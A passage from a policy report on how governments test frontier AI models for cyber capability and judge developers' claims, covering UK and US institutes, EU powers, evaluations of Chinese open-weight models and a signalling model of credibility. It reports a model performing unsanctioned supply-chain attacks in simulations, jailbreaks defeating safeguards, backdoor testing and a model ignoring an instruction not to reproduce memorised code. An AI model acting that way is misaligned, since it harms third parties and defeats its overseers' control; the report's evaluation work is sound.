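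AISI ran both models without their safeguards, so an ordinary customer could not have repeated the test. The NCSC used the results to urge British organisations to reassess their risks, but warned that the test did not prove AI could break into any well-defended organisation. The Prime Minister saw the findings before he spoke publicly about human control of AI. American agencies might have measured the same abilities, but they would have had less reason to write advice for British companies.

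### Could American results replace AISI's?

Britain could try to rely on American tests. The two countries' institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share research and model access, according to AISI. The NSA could also pass its results privately to GCHQ, the British intelligence agency that includes the NCSC. Rasser wants the US and its allies to recognise one another's security evaluations, partly to spare companies repeated reviews. He argues that most allied institutes lack the access, computing power and cleared staff to test frontier models themselves.

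Many allies would learn more from American results than from their own tests, but Britain's AISI is an exception. By Rasser's own figures, CAISI has about 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024, roughly a tenth of what AISI spends. If Britain relied on CAISI, it would replace the work of a large laboratory with that of a much smaller one, although the NSA's expertise might partly make up for this.

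British officials would also need details of the test results. If the NSA told them only that a model was above its classified threshold, the NCSC would not know which defences had failed or what to advise. The NSA's benchmark covers cyber capability, so its results might not include anything like AISI's finding that Astra attacked outsiders without permission. Executive Order 14409 does not give even the developer a right to see the results, so an ally would probably also see them only if American officials chose to share them.

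Even if the Americans shared everything, Britain would lose the benefit of a second test. In the Larch example, a thorough test missed a real ability 20% of the time. If two such tests made their errors independently, both would miss the ability only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If AISI just read the American result, the chance of a miss would stay at 20%. Two government institutes may share methods and blind spots, which would make the benefit smaller. But a second test can still be useful. AISI found conduct in Astra that OpenAI's own tests had missed.

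British ministers might also question CAISI's independence. The Commerce Secretary, whose department issued the June directive, can dismiss CAISI's leaders at will. Rasser agrees with critics that CAISI is too exposed to politics and wants Congress to protect it with fixed terms and secure funding. Until Congress does so, an ally would have to trust CAISI to share results that embarrass an American company or the administration.

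### Who should test first?

The senior official who spoke to Politico gave two reasons for putting the United States first. The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared new models with partners, and the developers were "American companies".

The security reason has some merit. HSF Kramer cites a June press report that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems. The government would have good reason to fix them before others can use the model. Mint suggests that officials may also worry about giving foreign governments a powerful model before the US has assessed it.

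But the White House can't say when American systems will be secure enough, since new flaws keep appearing. The argument therefore supports a short head start much better than an open-ended delay. Keeping models from AISI may also do little to keep them from hostile states. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told the Guardian that the companies' security would not prevent an adversary from stealing their models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). If he is right, the companies are a more obvious target than one allied laboratory.

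Washington can decide which government tests first because the companies are American, but their nationality is a weaker argument for making allies wait. American companies sell their models around the world, and attackers can use an American model against a British hospital. The British government replied to the Politico report that "these risks do not stop at national borders". An American official could answer that Britain could still test the models after the US had finished. That answer is reasonable only if the US finishes before release, so a deadline for the American review is important.

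RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, written in June, objects to the US using secret criteria to decide who gets early access. It contrasts this with the EU's AI Office, whose powers to evaluate models are set out in published law. But the article warns against treating pre-release access as inherently better, because tests at that stage can't show how useful a model will be in a real operation. This caution is fair for British ministers, since a test a month after release can still correct an exaggerated claim about what a model can do, though it comes too late to improve the safeguards at launch.

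If both governments tested at the same time, they would avoid most of these problems, but the US would give up the head start it wants. As a compromise, AISI could begin after a fixed number of days, even if the American review had not finished. Developers would also have to supply models early enough for both governments to do useful work, which the current voluntary agreements don't guarantee.

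Britain is trying to depend less on American technology. The minister who spoke in the Lords in June described £1.6 billion of investment in British AI companies and hardware. RUSI reports that a group including the defence company BAE Systems plans to design a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". A British model could be a fallback if Washington cut off access again, but it wouldn't help AISI check what Anthropic claims about Mythos. RUSI also expects American restrictions to push other countries towards open-weight models, many of them Chinese.

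## How do states without early access judge the claims?

Outside Britain and the United States, a government usually gets a new American model when customers do. It can test the model once it is on sale, use legal powers, borrow an ally's results, rely on private evaluators or look for indirect signs of progress, such as new data centres. Britain also lacked early access to Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. The United States lacks early access to Chinese models, since CAISI has announced no testing agreement with a Chinese developer.

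### Testing the product on sale

Any government can open an account and test a model on the day it goes on sale, and AISI relied on public models for its first published results. Governments need no agreement with the developer to do this, and they know they are testing the version that people use. This method works particularly well for safety claims, because officials in Tokyo who easily get past a model's filters can refute a claim that the filters are robust without anyone's help.

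When a state checks a claim about a model's ability, the developer's filters can hide what the underlying model can do. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares a Chinese model with several others, including Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. CAISI used versions of these three American models with the developers' filters switched off to measure what they could do. A tester in another country would get Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the filters on, and could use Mythos Preview only if Anthropic approved.

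Filters on commercial models might even reverse a ranking. A Security, an Israeli company, tested seven models on web applications that it had built with 14 flaws in each. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, found 93% and 86% of the flaws per run. None of the five commercial models from OpenAI, Google and xAI beat either. This result alone could mislead an official into thinking that China had overtaken the United States at hacking. A Security tested nothing from Anthropic, ran every model inside its own system of four agents, and used commercial products whose filters may have lowered their scores. CAISI and AISI, which can test American models without filters, have found the best of them well ahead of Chinese models.

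Some models never go on general sale. Developers run programmes, such as OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, that give vetted security researchers a less restricted version, and a foreign ministry could apply to join one. RUSI reports that researchers have complained of not knowing what kind of access they have received. The developer also decides who gets in, so a ministry that applies loses the main advantage of testing a public product, which is that it doesn't need the developer's approval.

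### The United States as an outsider

CAISI's official duties include judging foreign models. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the centre's new name, lists evaluations of "adversary" systems and of how widely people have adopted them. The centre also looks for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours activated by a secret trigger. It can do much of this without asking for access, because the leading Chinese developers have mostly published their models' weights.

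In September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The American models solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times more likely than the American ones to follow malicious instructions, such as instructions to leak passwords. In April 2026, CAISI tested the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the best American models overall (Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*).

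CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 explains the method in more detail. Z.ai, a company in Beijing, released the model on 16 June 2026, and the report is dated 8 July. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran them on its own servers. It sent no questions to Z.ai, so the company could neither read the test nor substitute a different model. CAISI ran a compressed copy because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to customers. It checked its setup by reproducing Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks. On mathematics, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai had supplied, and without it the scores were 5–10% lower.

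CAISI then put the models on a common scale with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. A model 400 points higher on this scale has ten times the odds of solving a task, so if one model solves a task half the time, the higher-scoring model should solve it about 91% of the time. CAISI expresses the gap in months by finding an earlier American model with a similar score. GLM-5.2 scored about the same overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. On cyber tasks, it scored about the same as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old.

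CAISI also tested Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2 was the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks, with ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding but found the comparison with Claude too generous. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than even the older Opus 4.6.

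GLM-5.2 would have looked closer to Opus 4.8 on public benchmarks. It trailed by 12 points on SWE-Bench Verified, a public coding test, compared with 19 on PortBench, and it scored slightly higher than Opus 4.8 on a public set of graduate-level science questions. Some public questions may have been in GLM-5.2's training data. The science test was also too easy to separate the models, since all five in CAISI's comparison scored over 90%.

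### How many months behind?

UK AISI published its own estimate in July. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* concludes that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow cyber tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The same closed models were still the closest matches at 50 million tokens. AISI also ran the models on its cyber ranges, and on one of these, The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gave the ranges less weight because it has only a few of them. It also couldn't tell whether the models got stuck because they lacked hacking skill or because they lost track of a long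 plan.

The published estimates differ by model, subject and evaluator.

| Chinese model | Evaluator | What the estimate covers | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Overall ability | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Narrow cyber tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Overall ability | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Narrow cyber tasks | 4 months |
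| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Cyber ranges | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI | Cyber | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI | Cyber | 6–7 months |

The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports the CAISI figure for GLM-5.3, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch AI's. If both count from the model's release in August, CAISI's estimate puts GLM-5.3 near the level of Mythos Preview, while Epoch AI's puts it nearer that of Opus 4.6. The two estimates use different tasks, so both could be right. But the choice between them matters to a government that wants to repair its systems before criminals can download a model as good as today's best.

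A minister can also misread a gap in months. It measures how long ago American models were at the Chinese model's level, not how long the Chinese developer will need to catch up. GLM-5.2 was only four months behind at cyber tasks in June, yet it scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, while Mythos Preview, announced in April, scored 57.2%. AISI warned that its estimate didn't show whether open-weight models would match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

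GLM-5.3 seems to have made up much of that distance within about two months. In Anthropic's tests, it developed working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, according to The Straits Times. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) also reports that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Anthropic's own. As a competitor, Anthropic has a commercial interest in that finding about safeguards. The attack results are more convincing because they make Anthropic's lead look smaller. GLM-5.3 looked weaker in Irregular's tests, where it completed three of 13 attack scenarios at least once. Astra completed nine of ten in a separate and somewhat different assessment.

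### What the downloaded version can hide

Testers depend on developers to keep publishing weights. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July but planned to publish its weights later, by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July. UK AISI and CAISI could run only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted.

Even so, they learned a good deal in a week. Kimi K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, while the best American models averaged 28.5. It completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the estimate of its true success rate is imprecise, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 2% to 40%. On ExploitBench, it never achieved the most serious result, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The most cyber-capable models achieved that result on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

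Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks while it tested and strengthened safety controls (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, about five weeks after the announcement. Z.ai's delay was reasonable, but it shows that when outsiders can assess a model depends on the developer, even if the model will eventually be open to everyone.

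Foreign laboratories may soon find it harder to test Chinese models. In October, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that "world-leading" language models could also face limits on their use abroad. Alibaba has since released the newest model in its Qwen series without the weights. Tencent reduced the offensive cyber capabilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Moonshot did the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. A foreign laboratory that tests Hy4 is therefore testing a version that may be much less capable than Tencent's best model.

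The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in a joint report on 20 November that Chinese models' behaviour and security may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. That is plausible, because a tester who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger could run thousands of tests without setting it off. The report has a classified annex, so outsiders can't judge all of its evidence.

Smaller institutes can test open-weight models too. Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of the government's Information-technology Promotion Agency, published a test of GLM-5.3 on 30 October. It found that the model was more than twice as capable of developing attack code as its predecessor, according to *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a report on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The test came out six weeks after CAISI's, but it gave Japan evidence from its own staff, who could choose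 the questions that mattered to Japanese companies.

Testing Chinese models can also help Japan judge American claims, though only indirectly. In April, Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview could build working attacks by itself, and few outsiders could verify this. Once Japanese testers had seen a downloadable model do similar things, they had good reason to believe that a stronger closed model could have done them in the spring. They still couldn't check how far ahead Anthropic's latest model was.

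### The European Union's legal powers

The European Union has a legal right to examine models, and British MPs would like the same for their own country. Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents and information from developers of general-purpose models. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The office can ask for access through the developer's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

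These powers could give the EU better evidence than a voluntary briefing would. A company risks a fine if it gives incorrect or misleading information in reply to a formal request, which is a much greater risk than it takes by exaggerating in an announcement on its website. The Commission could also ask for the full results behind a selective claim.

These powers do not give the EU early access, however. The Act applies to models placed on the EU market and exempts research, testing and development before then. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the Act's threshold for systemic risk, or of knowing that it will. Because the threshold is based mainly on the amount of computing used in training, the developer may know this well before release. The Commission may therefore learn that a powerful model is coming, but the exemption makes it hard to insist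 on testing it.

The gap is bigger when a model stays inside the United States. By limiting Mythos 5.1 to American organisations, Anthropic probably also kept it outside the Commission's reach. If Anthropic later supplied the model to European banks, the Commission would have a much stronger argument that it was on the EU market. A company that wanted to avoid an evaluation could keep its strongest models out of Europe, and the Commission would then have to judge them by public evidence alone.

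Even for models on sale in Europe, a legal right to access does not guarantee that the access is useful. RUSI wrote in June, before enforcement began, that developers were reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. It also said that the EU's code of practice asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" but does not define the term. The Commission therefore needs staff who know what to ask, including which versions of a model exist and which tests the company abandoned.

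An evaluation may also come late. One ground for using Article 92 is that the documents from an earlier request were insufficient, so the office may first have to request documents, wait for them and review them. That could easily take longer than the few months between one leading model and the next. The evaluation would still help the office enforce the law, but it would be less useful to ministers who want to know how good the newest models are.

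### Borrowed results

Australia has sought closer ties with the UK, which does have early access. Kanishka Narayan and Andrew Charlton, an Australian assistant minister, were due to sign a memorandum in Canberra on 25 May 2026 between the two countries' institutes. According to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, the institutes will share information on what frontier models can do, exchange research findings and develop good testing practice together. They may also exchange staff.

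The announcement does not mention sharing access to unreleased models. AISI may also need a developer's permission to pass on confidential results, but nobody has published the terms on which it tests. Australia's most reliable benefit is therefore help from people who know how to interpret AISI's public work. For example, when AISI reports that a model took over a simulated network, an Australian official can ask which defences the network lacked and whether an Australian hospital has them.

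Borrowing Britain's results also makes Australia depend on the developers that give Britain access. When Anthropic left AISI out of the testing of Mythos 5.1, AISI had no early results on that model to share with Australia. An Australian official could ask an American agency instead, but it might be unwilling to share.

Britain has similar ties in France and Germany. The AISI blog records a partnership with the French research institute Inria in February 2024 and a joint statement with Germany on AI safety and security in June 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which published the July guidance on automated tests, connects a larger group of institutes. Its members met in Seoul that month to continue their work on good practice.

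The network mostly shares methods, which helps countries without early access. If Japan and Britain use the same token budget and count successes the same way, Japan can compare its own results for GLM-5.3 with AISI's results for a closed model that Japan can't test. But a flaw in the shared methods could make both countries' results wrong.

### Independent evaluators

Private evaluators publish results that any government can read for free. Epoch AI's work is especially useful to a small ministry because it combines many benchmarks and updates its estimates as new models appear. Even governments with early access use such groups. In 2024 AISI paid Epoch AI to interview researchers about automating AI research and how to test for it.

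Epoch AI can do much of its work from public information, but that work then has the same weaknesses as the public benchmarks it relies on. METR's team inside Anthropic can investigate in more depth, so its reports may be the best evidence officials in Brussels or Delhi have about claims of automated AI research, for as long as Anthropic lets the team stay.

Private testers also notice problems that a score alone doesn't show. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 reached correct answers by repeatedly reproducing code from memory after being told not to. A ministry that saw only the score would have overestimated the model's skill.

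Evaluators also choose what to test, so a government worried about attacks on its power stations may find a dozen comparisons of coding ability but none involving the equipment it uses. It can pay a private group to run the missing test, but unless the developer agrees to give more access, the group will usually have the same filtered version of the model as any other customer.

### What Chinese readers learn about American models

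OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell their models in China, but Chinese users still gain access to them. Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used a commercially available model to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets in late 2025. The operators saw firsthand what the model could do, and probably learned more than they would have from a benchmark.

Chinese companies may also learn about American models by copying from them. The House committee claims that much of China's apparent progress depends on distilling American models, which means training a new model on their answers. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny relying on distillation. A company that collected answers on a large scale would learn in detail how the released product behaves, including the mistakes it makes, but much less about unreleased models or abilities that filters block.

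American publications are another source. In September the Chinese journal 文化纵横 translated *Red Lines*, a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and the news site Huxiu republished the translation as *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). *Red Lines* puts Chinese models 3 to 12 months behind American ones, and finds leading Chinese models only 5 to 10 percentage points behind GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 on a coding benchmark. The Chinese editors told readers to approach the report critically because, they said, it contained obvious American projection and did not represent objective facts.

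That warning is sensible because the report argues for action against Chinese AI, which gave its writers reason to stress how quickly China was catching up. A Chinese analyst who trusted the estimate could underestimate the American lead. The report also recommends that the US Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of a major model's release. If the assessments compared Chinese models with American ones, they would give Chinese readers more information about both.

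The Chinese state press also seems to have picked up an American estimate in October. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research service, calculated that the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by 3% on LiveBench, a public benchmark. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* gives the scores as 81.1 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 83.4 for Anthropic's model. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) then reported a gap of around 3%, the lowest on record, which is almost certainly Bloomberg's figure.

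The percentage is hard to interpret because two models with similar scores on one benchmark may be far apart on harder work. Another public index shows a much wider gap. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index scores of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese model, a difference of about 28%. The indices cover different models and the second comparison is later, but a reader who saw only the first figure would not expect a gap this large.

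### Chips, buildings and people

The substitutes described so far all need a model that somebody outside the company can use or examine, but indirect signs can appear earlier. A developer that wants to train a much larger model next year has to obtain chips, find a building and arrange a large supply of electricity. Satellite images may show the building, and records of grid connections may show roughly how much power it will draw. Epoch AI publishes data on AI data centres and chip sales, so a government can follow some of this without espionage.

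These signs are better evidence of what a company could do with its resources than of what it will achieve. Companies can use the same chips to train models or serve customers, and two companies with the same number of chips may get very different results. A government can still use the data to check whether a claim about the next model is physically plausible. If a company promises ten times more computing power by spring but has neither the chips nor the electricity, officials can reasonably doubt the date.

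The US government uses this kind of evidence about China, but it can easily mislead. Chinese companies have rented computing power from data centres elsewhere in Asia, so anyone who counted only the chips in China would have underestimated the computing power these companies had. The US Commerce Department has since tightened the rules for such rentals. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that Z.ai delayed its releases because it had less access to advanced chips. It also suggests that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. But DeepSeek is adapting its software to chips made by the Chinese company Huawei. If that works, a shortage of American chips will be a weaker guide to what DeepSeek can train.

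Distillation, or training a model on a rival's answers, can also cause errors. A company that does this may need less computing power than the rival did, so an estimate of its model's ability based on its data centres could be too low. The estimate could be too high if the rival blocks the copying. Tom's Hardware reports that American companies have strengthened their defences and made their models' reasoning harder to read, which could slow Chinese developers even if their chip supply stayed the same.

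Hiring gives weaker clues. If a company suddenly advertises for many chip designers or biologists, it probably plans to work in those fields, but the advertisements don't show whether the work succeeds. Patent applications take longer to become public, since patent offices usually publish them about 18 months after filing. By then the model that prompted an application may be several generations old. Companies also keep many training methods secret instead of patenting them.

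Intelligence agencies can also use intercepted messages, human sources and stolen documents. These may be the only way for a rival state to learn about a model that a company uses internally and never intends to sell. They can also correct a public claim, for instance if engineers privately discuss failures that the announcement left out. But an engineer's message may be a boast or a guess, and an agency that gets one document from a company may not know what the others contain. Agencies also keep this evidence secret to protect their sources, so outsiders can rarely catch mistakes.

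### The substitutes compared

The delays below run from a model's public release. "Depth" means how much a government can learn about what the model can do.

| Substitute | Delay | Depth | Dependence on others' goodwill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the product on sale | Days to weeks; no test at all for models that stay restricted | Good for safeguards, poor for abilities that filters block | Low for public products, high for restricted ones |
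| Testing open-weight models | From one week (Kimi K3) to about two months (Japan's test of GLM-5.3) | High for the published version; says little directly about closed models | Low once the weights are out, but the developer and its government decide whether to publish them |
| The EU's legal powers | Probably months | Potentially high, if officials know what to ask for | Low for models on the EU market; the powers probably don't reach others |
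| An ally's results | Weeks for published results, perhaps less for private ones | Depends on how much detail the ally shares | High: the ally must share, and usually needs the developer's cooperation first |
| Independent evaluators | Days to months | Varies from public benchmark scores to METR's access inside Anthropic | Low for work on public data, high for work inside a company |
| Chips, data centres and electricity | None; the signs can appear a year or more before release | Low: shows resources but not results | Low, though companies can hide rented computing power |
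| Hiring and patents | Hiring may come before release; patent applications usually take 18 months to appear | Low | Low |
| Intelligence collection | Can come before release | Varies widely and is hard to check | Low, unless the material comes from an ally |

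## Who learns the result, and would a rival believe it?

States without early access need these substitutes largely because the governments with access don't publish everything they find. Each group further from the laboratory gets less detail. A rival state gets the least and has reason to doubt what it gets.

### From the laboratory outwards

The developer usually learns the result first, because it can't repair a weakness in its filters without knowing how the testers got through. NIST says CAISI's agreements support "voluntary product improvements". Developers may have less access to results from the classified American process, because the executive order lets the Director of the NSA decide when to share assessments with them, as the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) pointed out in a June letter to two White House officials.

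Other agencies may also learn the result. According to NIST, CAISI leads the government's unclassified evaluations and coordinates with the intelligence agencies and the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security. Those agencies may share less with CAISI in return. The Wall Street Journal's *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* (2026) reported that the White House published a national-security memo in early June whose section on AI threats mentioned security officials but not CAISI. If the NSA's secret test contradicted a company's claim, CAISI's staff might never hear about it.

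Allies see some results, for example when AISI and CAISI test a model together, but mostly they exchange methods.

The public sees only some of the results. Narayan said in April that AISI had tested over 30 models. The titles and summaries in AISI's index of posts, up to late October, name only nine closed models, all from Anthropic or OpenAI. They name no Google models, although Google DeepMind has promised AISI priority access. Some posts may discuss other models in the text. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, pools two years of evaluations. It helps readers judge how fast the field is moving, but pooled results can't confirm or refute one company's claim about one model.

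A rival's analysts can read whatever the public can, and spies may get them more information. They could learn from AISI's reports that Mythos Preview really was good at carrying out attacks, but they have only the developers' claims about most of the other models AISI has tested.

### The developer's version and the tester's version

The public often first hears about a government test from the company that made the model. Anthropic announced its upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024 and mentioned that the British and American institutes had both tested it before release, but gave none of their findings. The institutes published their report four weeks later. The American team had found that publicly available jailbreaks got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. Someone who read only the announcement could easily have taken the mention of government testing as an endorsement.

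OpenAI was more open about Astra, since its system card included the unfavourable results of AISI's simulation. But from 3 to 28 September the card was the main public account of those results, and it presented them alongside OpenAI's own, mostly favourable tests. AISI then published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* and began its summary with the finding that Astra carried out such attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models. The two accounts are compatible, but readers of the card would probably remember a well-behaved model with one bad result, rather than mainly the bad result, as readers of AISI's summary would.

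The order of publication matters because most people read about a model in the week of its launch. AISI could avoid the problem by publishing on the same day as the developer, if it had finished its analysis and the developer had no right to object. It's unclear from the public terms of AISI's agreements whether developers have that right.

CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 has a better format because readers can see which claims CAISI checked. For each subject, CAISI printed the claim made by the developer, Z.ai, next to its own results. It also noted where Z.ai had published no results, as with cyber attacks and safeguards.

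### Did CAISI stop publishing?

The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June 2026 that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government put Trump's order on classified tests into effect. Trump had signed the order a week earlier. The newspaper cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, who also said White House officials had told CAISI to take down its May announcement about working with Google, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI was still testing models internally.

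The White House neither confirmed nor denied this. Its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, said the whole administration was working closely together and Cairncross was doing excellent work. The newspaper presented national security as the reason for the halt, but also reported that some officials saw the move as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing.

Members of both parties took the report seriously. Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". In August Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the Commerce Secretary why the government had blocked CAISI's assessments.

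CAISI's later publications show that any halt was incomplete. Its GLM-5.2 report is dated 8 July but cites Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so this version must have come out more than five weeks after the newspaper's story. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 followed on 23 July, and CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. In August, Leicht's *Locked Down*, an essay on government control of AI, described CAISI's "unlikely return from what seemed like a deathbed".

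Yet on 8 November AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. The three assessments that followed the June story all concern Chinese models, so AP may have meant reports on American models, or CAISI may have stopped again after September. The evidence for some kind of halt is good, but officials have not confirmed it, and the White House did not answer AP's specific questions about CAISI.

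Even those assessments may cover less than before. Khanna complained that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration had told it to do so "as appropriate" in its AI Action Plan. The GLM-5.2 report is consistent with his complaint, since it covers capabilities, security and safeguards but has no section on censorship.

Some results for American models did become public, because CAISI's report on the Chinese model GLM-5.2 used them for comparison. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview scored 57.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%. On CTF-Archive, a set of difficult capture-the-flag challenges, GPT-5.5 scored 70.5% and Mythos Preview 65.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. An official in Delhi or Beijing could therefore learn from the report that Anthropic had a large lead over OpenAI in one kind of hacking and no clear lead in another.

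The centre's independence affects how much foreign readers trust its reports. Two former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's leaders to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money. Both could happen, but either would probably make a Chinese analyst trust the centre less.

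### Why a government's word may not be enough

A government that tests a model and finds that the developer exaggerated could tell its rivals, but they might not believe it. The political scientist James Fearon explained why in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), an article about why states fight when a peaceful deal would leave both better off.

Fearon's starting point is that war destroys things both sides value. Suppose that states A and B dispute a territory worth 1, that A would win a war with probability p, and that fighting would cost them c_A and c_B. A expects to gain p − c_A from a war, and B expects 1 − p − c_B. Both therefore prefer any peaceful division in which A's share is between

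p − c_A and p + c_B

If p is 0.5 and each side's cost is 0.1, any deal that gives A between 40% and 60% of the territory is better for both than fighting. But suppose A believes its chance of winning is 0.8, while B still thinks A's chance is 0.5. A now insists on at least 70%, B will concede at most 60%, and no deal satisfies both.

The two states could avoid this by comparing what they know, but Fearon argues that each has private information about its strength and a reason to misrepresent it, because a state that seems stronger gets a better deal. Weak states would also claim to be strong, so a bare claim of strength proves little. He thought states could also fail to reach a deal because they couldn't trust each other to keep it, but private information is more relevant to testing.

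One of his examples is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put his own side's chances at about even. Japan knew from its superior intelligence service that Russia was weaker in the region than the Russians thought. But the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had told them this. And if Japan had tried to prove it by explaining how it planned to win, the Russians could have prepared for the attack.

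A rival might not believe what a government announces about an AI model. If the United States said that an American model was weaker than its developer claimed, China would have to consider whether the statement was true or meant to make it relax. China would have as much reason to doubt an announcement that the model was as strong as claimed, since the United States might want to look strong in negotiations or help an American company before a stock listing. To remove the doubt, the US government might have to reveal how it tests models and what they can do.

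Fearon's point about information applies whenever a statement is easy to make and would benefit the speaker even if it were false. He was writing about war, but the point can also apply to the many ways states compete over AI that fall well short of war.

### An exaggerated claim

Larch, the invented model from the chapter on testing, is useful here too. In this example, its developer is based in state A and claims that Larch can break into well-defended networks. Analysts in A and in its rival, B, think the claim is 60% likely to be true. A's testers then run the thorough test from that chapter (80% detection, 5% false positives), and Larch fails. A's estimate falls to 24%, but B doesn't know about the test, so its estimate stays at 60%.

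A can keep quiet. If B thinks that A never comments on such claims, B learns nothing from the silence. But if A usually corrects its companies' exaggerations, B may take the silence as a sign that the claim is true.

A can also deny the claim. Suppose B thinks that A would issue a denial 90% of the time if the claim were false, and 60% of the time if it were true, because A might want to hide a real advantage. B's estimate after the denial is

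(0.6 × 0.6) ÷ (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 50%

The denial is true, but it changes B's estimate by only ten points. If B thought A was equally likely to issue a denial in both cases, the estimate wouldn't change at all.

Finally, A can publish the test so that B can run it. If B gets the same version of Larch and the model fails, B's estimate falls to 24%, the same as A's, and B doesn't have to trust A. But B may be able to buy only the public version, whose filters could have caused the failure. If these filters cut the test's detection rate to 40%, B's estimate falls only to 49%.

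| What A does | B's estimate that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| Keeps quiet, as it always does | 60% |
| Denies the claim | 50% |
| Publishes a test that B repeats on the filtered version | 49% |
| Publishes a test that B repeats on the version A tested | 24% |

These numbers are all illustrative, but they show that B needs a suitable version of the model as well as the published test. Without that version, B's own test may be about as weak evidence as A's denial.

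A's private knowledge could even lead it to misread B. A's officials no longer take Larch very seriously, so when B reacts to the advertisement by suddenly expanding its AI programme, they may read this as aggression. They would need to remember that B has not seen their test.

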